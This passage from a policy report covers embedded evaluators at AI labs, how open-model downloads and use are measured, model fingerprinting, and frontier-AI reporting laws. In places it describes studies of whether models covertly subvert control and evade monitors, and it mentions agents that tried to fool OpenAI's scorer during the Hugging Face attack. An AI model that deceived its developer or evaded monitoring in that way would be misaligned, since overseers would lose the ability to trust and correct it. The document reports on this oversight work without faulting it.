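| When do assessments happen? | At the company's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | The parties settle all four in advance; evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the company |
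| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter; the company may redact only sensitive information |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No set route, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; later, the government if the board fails to act |

Continuous presence is the most demanding of these, and the best supported. Internal systems change so quickly that a report on them can be out of date soon after it appears. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may grow reluctant to criticise them, a risk that short visits don't carry. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators or having their colleagues from outside the company review the findings. Rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes continuous presence worthwhile.

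### OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside review team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and reports its statement that the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi gives the fullest account of the terms, quoting both OpenAI and the assessors.

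| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; relevant code, data and checkpoints; approved staff | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | None reported | Samples of checkpoints, agents' transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
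| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, including unreleased ones; tests and results; some researchers | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | None reported | Training runs, through Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

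METR can choose what to look for within the one training run it is reviewing. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can look only at the models and periods that OpenAI agrees to, so it could confirm the third claim only for those models and periods.

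OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that OpenAI can still limit the evidence that Apollo publishes, so readers may be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI in July and August that had worse terms. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

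A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If the week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no logs to check. If OpenAI also declines to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

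TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* says the idea of embedding evaluators came from Anthropic, but OpenAI seems to be the first to act on it. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, because METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring on site for three weeks in March and later spent 11 weeks examining how far AI had sped up the company's research. However, neither project was the permanent team that Amodei promised, and press reports in November did not describe such a team in operation.

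### Does the pilot keep the promise?

Many safety researchers say that OpenAI's new safety program isn't enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

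Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, who had worked at Apollo and co-wrote its 2025 paper on internal deployment, recalls asking colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three may well hold a grudge, but they also know better than most people what OpenAI's staff can see that outsiders could not. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them involved improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

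The case for starting small is reasonable. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step, and its team alone will spend 24 person-months on it, more than 30 times the three weeks that one METR employee spent on the March pilot at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues themselves accept temporary reviews when evaluators are scarce or are trying out a new subject, as long as nobody treats these reviews as equal to continuous assessment.

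These arguments justify a short pilot on a few subjects, but not restrictions on whom assessors can talk to about them, because a narrow question can still need an answer from someone who is not on the approved list. Access to Slack is harder to decide. Its channels mix safety discussions with business strategy and personal matters, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that access to them is hard to limit. OpenAI could open only the channels of the teams under assessment.

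Fixing the questions in advance also weakens the main reason for having assessors inside, which is that they may find problems nobody thought to ask about. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a kind of testing that OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover. An assessor who had agreed in June to study a different model or a different month would probably have missed it too. None of the pilot's four assessors is mainly examining the restrictions meant to keep agents contained, which Charnock and colleagues consider one of three essential subjects. Thezvi adds that no assessor is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

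Goodfire's role is the least independent. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as outside scrutiny.

So the pilot improves on testing before release, but it does not give assessors employee-like access. OpenAI could provide that by widening the terms when METR's monitoring review and Transluce's second phase begin. More access alone would not remove the limits on what Transluce can publish. It can study OpenAI's unreleased models but can't tell the public what it finds about those that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

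## Tracking how released models spread

Outsiders have many figures on released models, but the figures conflict. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba announced that Qwen, its family of open-weight models, had passed 3 billion downloads. A day earlier Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads for the year so far, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Reports also differ on the period the 3 billion covers. Rai (2026) gives it as the total for the past six months, while Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* gives it as an all-time total. None of these figures measures how many people use Qwen.

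### Four things called adoption

People use "adoption" to mean four different things. Someone can download a model's weights. They can adapt the model into a derivative, for example by training it further on their own material or compressing it to fit a smaller computer. They can run it on their own machines or through a company that sells access. They can also use its output, often without knowing which model produced it.

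Suppose a law firm in Seoul downloads a Qwen model once, trains it on old contracts, runs it for 200 lawyers and sends the resulting documents to clients. Hugging Face records one download. There is no public record of the derivative model unless the firm publishes it, and the 200 users aren't counted because the firm runs the model on its own computers. The only public trace of the output is whatever a detector might find in the documents.

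### How the ATOM Report counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measures the first three kinds of adoption for about 1,500 prominent open models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text. It leaves out image generators and small specialised models, such as classifiers, which can dominate download counts without having much influence on the technology.

A download is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand its download records for six leading developers for the period up to 10 July 2025. Since then, their own program has recorded every public model's download total each day.

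The older records contained large unexplained spikes, so the researchers removed outliers using the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. Suppose a model gets between 1,000 and 1,200 downloads on the middle half of days. The range is 200, and the usual rule treats any day above 1,200 + 1.5 × 200 = 1,500 as an outlier. The rule would remove a single day with 50,000 downloads, but it would miss a program that adds 600 downloads every day, because that raises the ordinary days as well.

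To find derivative models, Lambert and Brand use a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They count a derivative only if its parent is on their list and it has had more than five downloads, and they exclude copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. To see which models people run, they use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter gave them token counts for the ten leading open models in each month. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models process.

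By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had taken the lead in late July 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, more than all American and European models combined. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models, and in January Chinese models produced 72.7% of the tokens in OpenRouter's open-model data.

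These figures help check Alibaba's claim of three billion downloads. Qwen gained 154 million downloads in February, so it had fewer than 790 million at the end of 2025. Adding the 2.045 billion that Hugging Face counted for 2026 gives an all-time total below 2.84 billion. Three billion is believable for all time, but hard to believe for six months unless Alibaba also counted other sites.

It is clearer that China leads than by how much. The outlier filter covers only the older data, so download spikes since August 2025 count in full, and the lead grew from 23 million to 428 million in those months. China also took the lead within weeks of the change in method. The change can't explain the whole shift, because derivative models and token use on OpenRouter also moved toward China, and neither measure depends on the filter. Lambert and Brand give a total of over 3 billion downloads for the same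 models and period, but their regional figures add up to 2.04 billion. Outlier removal may account for some of that gap.

The measures agree much more closely about countries than about companies. Meta's Llama family is second to Qwen in cumulative downloads, with 476 million, and about a tenth of new derivative models are still based on it. But its share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that no Llama model made the monthly top ten. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, had 27.2% of those tokens within weeks of its release in December 2025, without a comparable number of downloads.

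### The Relative Adoption Metric

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Small models are cheaper to run, and programs load them more often in automated tests. The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) therefore compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ the tenth-highest count among leading models of similar size at that age

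Alibaba released Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, in February 2026. It had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The tenth-highest count at that age among leading models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 24,000, so its score is 166,000 ÷ 24,000, or about 6.9. The published score is 6.97, presumably because it uses unrounded counts. Lambert and Brand used the tenth-highest count instead of the average because one hugely popular model can raise the average about tenfold.

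The adjustment matters most when comparing models of different sizes. After 60 days, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads and OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B had 6.5 million. GPT-OSS 120B had the higher score at that point, 13.68 against 4.09, because far fewer people download models that large.

An early score can still be misleading. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release, which gave it a score of 0.59. By 23 May 2026, when it was less than 180 days old, it had 16 million, which put it fourth among the largest models. Unless the two figures cover different versions, downloads rose about 25-fold in under three months. The increase could have come from many new users or from a program downloading the model repeatedly, and the count would be the same in both cases.

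### A count from Hugging Face's own records

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had better data for *Economies of Open Intelligence* because several of them work at Hugging Face. They used its internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. After they dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, 851,000 models of every kind remained, including image generators and classifiers. These accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

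They also usually ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M each time they run.

Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. This was the first time China had led. The finding supports the ATOM Report on timing, even though Longpre and colleagues cleaned their data differently and included many more kinds of model.

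The two counts differ on which Chinese developer leads. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking, DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In the ATOM data, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had only 128 million by the following January. The one-a-day limit probably lowers Qwen's count more than DeepSeek's, because programs often fetch Qwen's small models repeatedly. The one-year window also leaves out Qwen's older models, which are still popular.

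Another reason is that many people get their models from intermediaries. Groups such as lmstudio-community, which compress and repackage other developers' models, had more than 22% of recent downloads. If someone downloads a compressed Qwen model from such a group, Longpre and colleagues credit the group in some analyses and Alibaba in others. The ATOM list concentrates on developers' main releases, so it would probably miss the download.

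Even a simple total depends on which models it includes. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, explains why the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, published very different numbers from the ATOM project. CAISI's count included GPT-2, a model from 2019, which put OpenAI ahead of everyone. Google's total came mostly from models that analyse text or images rather than generate text.

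### What makes a model Chinese?

Lambert and Brand assign each model to the United States, China or Europe based on the headquarters of the organisation that released it. They list AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, as American, and Hugging Face, based in New York, as European. These two choices hardly affect the totals.

Longpre and colleagues use headquarters too, but put individuals and international or online groups in separate categories. Individuals' models received 33.8% of recent downloads and the groups' models 23.8%, so 57.6% of downloads went to models not assigned to a country. China's lead of 1.3 points comes from the remaining 42.4%. The team could perhaps have found out where many of the individuals live, but chose not to, to protect their privacy.

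Some models have mixed origins. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own model R1, and it had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. The ATOM rule counts it as Chinese because DeepSeek released it. It would count as American if Longpre and colleagues credited it to its base model. The American label is more useful to someone worried about a hidden flaw in the original weights, while the Chinese label is more useful to someone interested in whose answers the model imitates.

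### One download, a million users

A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the model's download count. A software team whose automated tests download the same model 50 times a day for 100 days adds 5,000, even though nobody reads the model's answers.

| Measure | Company with a million users | Tests with no users |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in the ATOM data | 1 | 5,000 |
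| Downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data | 1 | 100 if all the requests come from one user, and none once the model is a year old |
| Derivative models | 0, unless the company publishes an adapted version | 0 |
| OpenRouter tokens | 0, unless the company sells access through OpenRouter | 0 |

The ATOM rule makes the useless case look 5,000 times as important as the useful one, and de-duplication only reduces this to 100 times. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems, but argue that the broad trends hold because they appear in every other source of usage data. This is a good defence of the comparison between China and the United States, but a weaker one for individual models, as the example of Llama shows.

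The errors in download counts probably also favour developers of small models. Companies probably serve large models to many users from a single copy, while programs mostly download small ones. Qwen has 44% of downloads of models below 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion, so the gap in use between the two is probably narrower than the gap in total downloads.

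In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models' downloads with their likes, which require a person to log in and click. Across 66,909 models, the rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the mismatch arises because they compared one month of downloads with a lifetime of likes. Still, downloads, which programs can make automatically, are a poor guide to a model's popularity with people.

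### Counting adaptations

Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, while Hugging Face counted 151,448. Hugging Face's autumn report (2026) put the number at more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba's count may include derivatives on other sites, or ones whose uploaders didn't name a parent model.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the tags to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 direct descendants, five had further training and the other 13 were compressed copies. A count of derivatives can therefore consist mostly of the same model in different file sizes, which is why Lambert and Brand exclude some of these copies.

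The trees show only the relations that uploaders document. Laufer and colleagues found that child models tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. An uploader who breaches the parent's licence also has a reason to leave out the parent's name.

Derivative counts work best for showing which models developers build on at a given time. The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) describes a think tank's study of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August. Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. Almost all of the models with a Chinese base, 864 in total, were built on Qwen.

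The headline refers to services, but the study counted published models. It would count a student's ten uploaded experiments as ten models and miss a bank that runs Qwen for its customers without publishing a model. Most published models attract little attention. Wu and colleagues found that 93% of the 967,002 models that were at least six months old and above a minimum file size had fewer than two likes.

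### Counting the text that models produce

Token counts come closer to measuring use, because generating tokens requires running a model. OpenRouter's customers used 188 trillion tokens in the week of 19 to 25 October 2026, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. Chinese models processed 93.5 trillion of them and American models 22.5 trillion. The other 72 trillion were presumably processed by models from other countries or by smaller models that the analysts didn't classify.

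Here too, the share depends on which total is used. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models had 72.7% of tokens among leading open models in January 2026. For February, CNBC put their share of OpenRouter use at 6% to 13%, as cited in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. CNBC's figure apparently covers every model on OpenRouter, including closed ones such as Claude. Both figures can be right if the leading open models had roughly 8% to 18% of all traffic at the time.

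Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure, arguing that it has a limited range of models and users and that its figures lean towards models people can't easily buy elsewhere. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in them. Prices also affect the figures, since a free version of a MiniMax model came third in that October week. A model's share of tokens also differs from its share of users, because an agent working overnight can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking questions.

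### What repositories miss

A public repository has no record of what happens to a model after someone copies it. Companies keep their own copies, and cloud providers store popular models so that customers don't have to fetch them from Hugging Face. The providers know which models they store, but as with training runs, outsiders rarely see their records.

Models also spread through other sites, such as ModelScope, which Lambert and Brand mention, and some circulate on dark-web forums. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models by July 2026, almost nine times the ATOM figure for March. Other platforms, other kinds of model and four more months of growth could all contribute to the difference, but Global Times reported the figure without a method, so readers cannot tell how much each contributes.

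Stolen weights would leave even less evidence, because a thief can run the model privately and never upload it. If the model did appear on Hugging Face, it would probably have a new name and no parent tag, since a closed model has no public page there for the tag to point to.

A company can imitate a closed model without copying its weights by asking it questions and training a new model on the answers, a process known as distillation. No repository records the connection between the two models. The closed model's developer might notice odd patterns in its customers' questions, but distillation can take so few examples that there may be little to notice.

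### Identifying a model without its label

In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) survey several methods researchers have developed to recognise a model when nobody says what it is.

A fingerprint is a distinctive reply that the developer trains into the model, such as a nonsense phrase in answer to a secret question. An investigator can ask a suspected service the question to test whether it runs the model, without seeing its weights. A weight watermark is a pattern hidden in the weights, so the investigator needs a copy of them to look for it.

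A lineage test can work on models that carry no mark. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained from scratch. Laufer and colleagues cite a finding that models higher in a family tree tend to have larger weights, which could help tell parent from child.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it is likely to miss |
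|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Permission to ask the model questions | Copies whose owners have trained the reply away or block the question |
| Weight watermark | The weights of the suspected copy | Copies that nobody publishes, and copies whose owners have changed the weights heavily |
| Lineage test | The weights of both models | Imitations trained only on another model's answers |
| Detection of AI-written text | Enough published text | Which model wrote it, in most cases |

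Bengio and colleagues give no error rates for these methods, but even a low rate of false matches matters when testing millions of models. Suppose a developer trains ten secret replies into its model and treats any model that gives at least three of them as a copy. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each reply, the test would wrongly flag about one unrelated model in 9,000. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, so testing them all would produce about 340 false matches.

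If a thief retrained a stolen copy until each reply had only a 20% chance of surviving, the test would catch the copy about 32% of the time. Accusing on the basis of a single reply would raise this to 89%, but would also wrongly accuse almost one in ten unrelated models. A fingerprint is therefore much better for confirming a suspicion about one model than for searching through all of them.

Lineage tests have a similar problem with numbers and a bigger one with access, because the models investigators most want to trace, such as stolen ones, are the least likely to have public weights. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus still listed tools for tracing harmful open-weight models and their actions as a research priority. In it, Bengio and colleagues noted that the spread of weights is irreversible once they are public.

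### Looking for AI in published text

The last kind of adoption, using a model's output, can sometimes be detected in the text. Developers can watermark the text by making a model favour certain words in a pattern that a program can recognise. This helps only if the developer adds the watermark, and people can remove or forge it with fairly simple changes.

Detectors look for statistical signs of AI writing without help from the model's developer. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. Pangram splits a document into sections and estimates the share that AI wrote. As a check on false alarms, they included documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged almost nothing in them. For 2026, it flagged an average of 7% of the text in the Chinese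 documents and 5% in the American ones.

The ranges of uncertainty are wide, 2% to 12% for China and 1% to 11% for the United States, so it isn't clear from the study which government uses AI more. Only four of the ten sources had a statistically significant change. In China, two of the highest figures came from the internet regulator and the science ministry, which help make policy. In the United States, the highest figures came from an army journal and press articles by DARPA, the military research agency. The White House science office showed no sign of AI writing, but its 2026 sample was five documents.

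The 2021 check is sensible, but it measures only false alarms. It doesn't show how much AI writing the detector misses, especially after an official has edited it. Few independent researchers have tested Pangram on Chinese, and the company helped pay for the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan also cite evidence that earlier detectors were biased against people who write English as a second language.

The detector's main limitation for tracking particular models is that it doesn't identify which model wrote a text. If it did, analysts might learn whether Chinese ministries use Chinese models or American ones they aren't supposed to have. Atkinson and O'Bryan consider adding this ability the most important improvement.

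Better tracing would also strengthen the privacy objection. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad monitoring could let companies or governments watch legitimate research and private use. Open-weight models are attractive partly because a hospital or a journalist can use them without anyone watching. A model that reported where it was running would take away that privacy, while a competent thief would disable the reporting. Fingerprints are less intrusive because someone has to query the model to check for them, and only services that accept outside queries are exposed. Text detectors can harm people who never used AI, so Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend publishing overall trends and uncertainty instead of claims about single documents. They also warn that evidence of a rival's AI use could feed a race.

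### The American plan of 2024

The US government once had a plan to use evidence of this kind. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, studied whether to restrict the release of powerful open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for ever, and recommended three steps:

1. Collect evidence on what open and closed models can do and how people use them.
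2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set for each risk.
3. Act when a threshold is crossed, for example by restricting access to weights.

For each risk, the government would choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses in advance. The NTIA also gave a reason not to base thresholds on size alone. President Biden's executive order on AI, which had commissioned the study, defined the most worrying models partly as having tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B is too small to qualify, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. The NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

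President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA expected to test leading models before and after release, became CAISI that June. CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek's models and published download counts, the kind of evidence the first step called for.

The NTIA's most useful idea was probably the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. The Singapore Consensus put it at three to 12 months in July 2026, and Hugging Face's autumn report put it at two to five months. The estimates come from different tests, so they don't prove that the runway is shrinking, but two to five months would leave very little time to write a rule.

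Download counts are of limited use to a government that is considering restrictions, because downloads start only after a model's weights are public. By then, the NTIA warned, it may be impossible to remove the model's abilities from circulation. Early warning therefore has to come from tests of closed models, including ones that companies haven't released.

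## Laws, promises and disputes over who may demand information

A government that wants early warning about unreleased models has to get the information from their developers. Three American states, the European Union and China require developers to provide some of it, while the US federal government mostly asks them to provide it voluntarily.

### Five sets of rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, whose definitions match those in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* almost word for word. Both laws treat anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP as a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million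 in the previous year.

| Rules and starting date | Who must report | What | To whom and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for large ones | Safety framework; report on each new model; risks of internal use; critical safety incidents | The public, by the time of release; the state's emergency office every three months on internal use and within 15 days on incidents | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions; yearly anonymised incident figures from 2027 |
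| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and within 72 hours on incidents | As in California, with incident figures from 2028; a list of large developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | The state's emergency agency; incidents within 72 hours, also to the Attorney General | Frameworks, model reports and audit results, under the Act's rules on publication |
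| European Union, AI Act (August 2025 for these duties) | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notice that a model passes the threshold; technical documentation; summary of training data; serious incidents | The European Commission: notice within two weeks, incidents without undue delay, documentation on request | The summary of training data; a list of the models above the threshold |
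| China, interim measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Companies offering the public services that can sway public opinion | Security assessment; details of the algorithm | The internet regulator, in practice before launch | A list of registered services |

New York ordinarily requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is new mainly in requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other state does so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes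 that the audit and safety framework requirements begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the state that a training run has begun. The European notice can arrive earlier, because the two weeks start when a developer knows that its model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. But the AI Act requires this notice from companies that supply models to the European market, so a company with no plans to do so does not have to give it.

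The revenue test leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, presumably earns far less than $500 million a year. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and did not release it, California would require it to report critical safety incidents, but not to produce a safety framework or summaries of internal risks.

Few events count as critical safety incidents under the California and New York laws. Both list four kinds, three of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

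The July attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year, may not qualify under either law. Nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident. The agents were trying to fool OpenAI's scorer, which looks like deceiving the developer, but OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

The reporting deadlines wouldn't have helped much either. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and announced it the next day. New York's 72 hours would have run until 23 July, and California's 15 days until 4 August. Both periods start when the developer finds out, so neither would have shortened the 12 days in which OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. A requirement to monitor the agents would have helped more.

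Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states' laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means any major developer in the world. This is truer of released models than of internal ones. The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a Californian company could avoid the Act for an internal model by not developing, deploying or operating it there.

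New York's fines are small for the companies the rule covers. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that never files its ownership statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

### Registers of developers, services and models

Officials can enforce a reporting duty only against companies they know about. A register helps by making companies identify themselves, and existing laws use three kinds of register.

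New York will require large developers to register by filing a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and to renew it every two years. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without one. The Act describes penalties for failing to file, filing false information or not paying the office's costs, but it describes no power to refuse a statement, as a licensing authority could refuse a licence. The statement also contains nothing about particular models, so New York will not learn from it how many unreleased models a company has.

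China registers generative AI services, and its rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. A model that only a company's own staff use therefore does not appear in the register. For public services, registration works much like a licence, because the regulator can delay a launch until it is satisfied with the security assessment.

The European Commission's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP comes closest to a register of models, but it covers only those intended for the European market.

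A full model register would list every model above a threshold from the start of training, whether or not the developer planned to release it. The developer would give the planned compute and a contact, then update the entry when training ended, when staff began using the model, and when it was released or retired. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each entry took an official two days a year, 200 entries would occupy about two full-time staff, a small workload for a register that would let officials know which company to ask for information.

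It is hard to decide when a changed model should count as a new one in a register of models. SB 53 lets each large developer define this in its own framework. If one company opened a new entry every quarter and another only for a new pre-training run, the first would seem to have several times as many models. A register would need one rule for all developers, such as requiring a new entry whenever further training adds more than a fixed amount of compute. Like a register of tests, it would have to stay sealed until release, with the public seeing only totals until then.

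### What SB 53 has produced so far

California's law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. The report proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design and publish their own safety practices and the state checks them.

The law's most visible result is a set of documents that mostly would have existed without it. The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card. The law changed the legal status of these documents. A large developer can no longer quietly drop its framework, and it breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney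 General can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The other results are confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. The public therefore has no official count of how many incidents companies reported in the incident-reporting law's first year. The state's report may contain little more than that count, because so few developers are above the threshold that describing an incident could easily identify the company.

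*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 colleagues, treats California's SB 53 as an experiment still being set up. It credits the law with inspiring those in New York and Illinois, but says California still has to make good choices on matters including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

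Other assessments are more critical. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. That judgement depends heavily on the principles, which come from a framework outside the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, since California can collect companies' statements but has no routine audit to compare them with, a gap that Illinois will start to fill in 2028.

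### From a federal order to an unpublished framework

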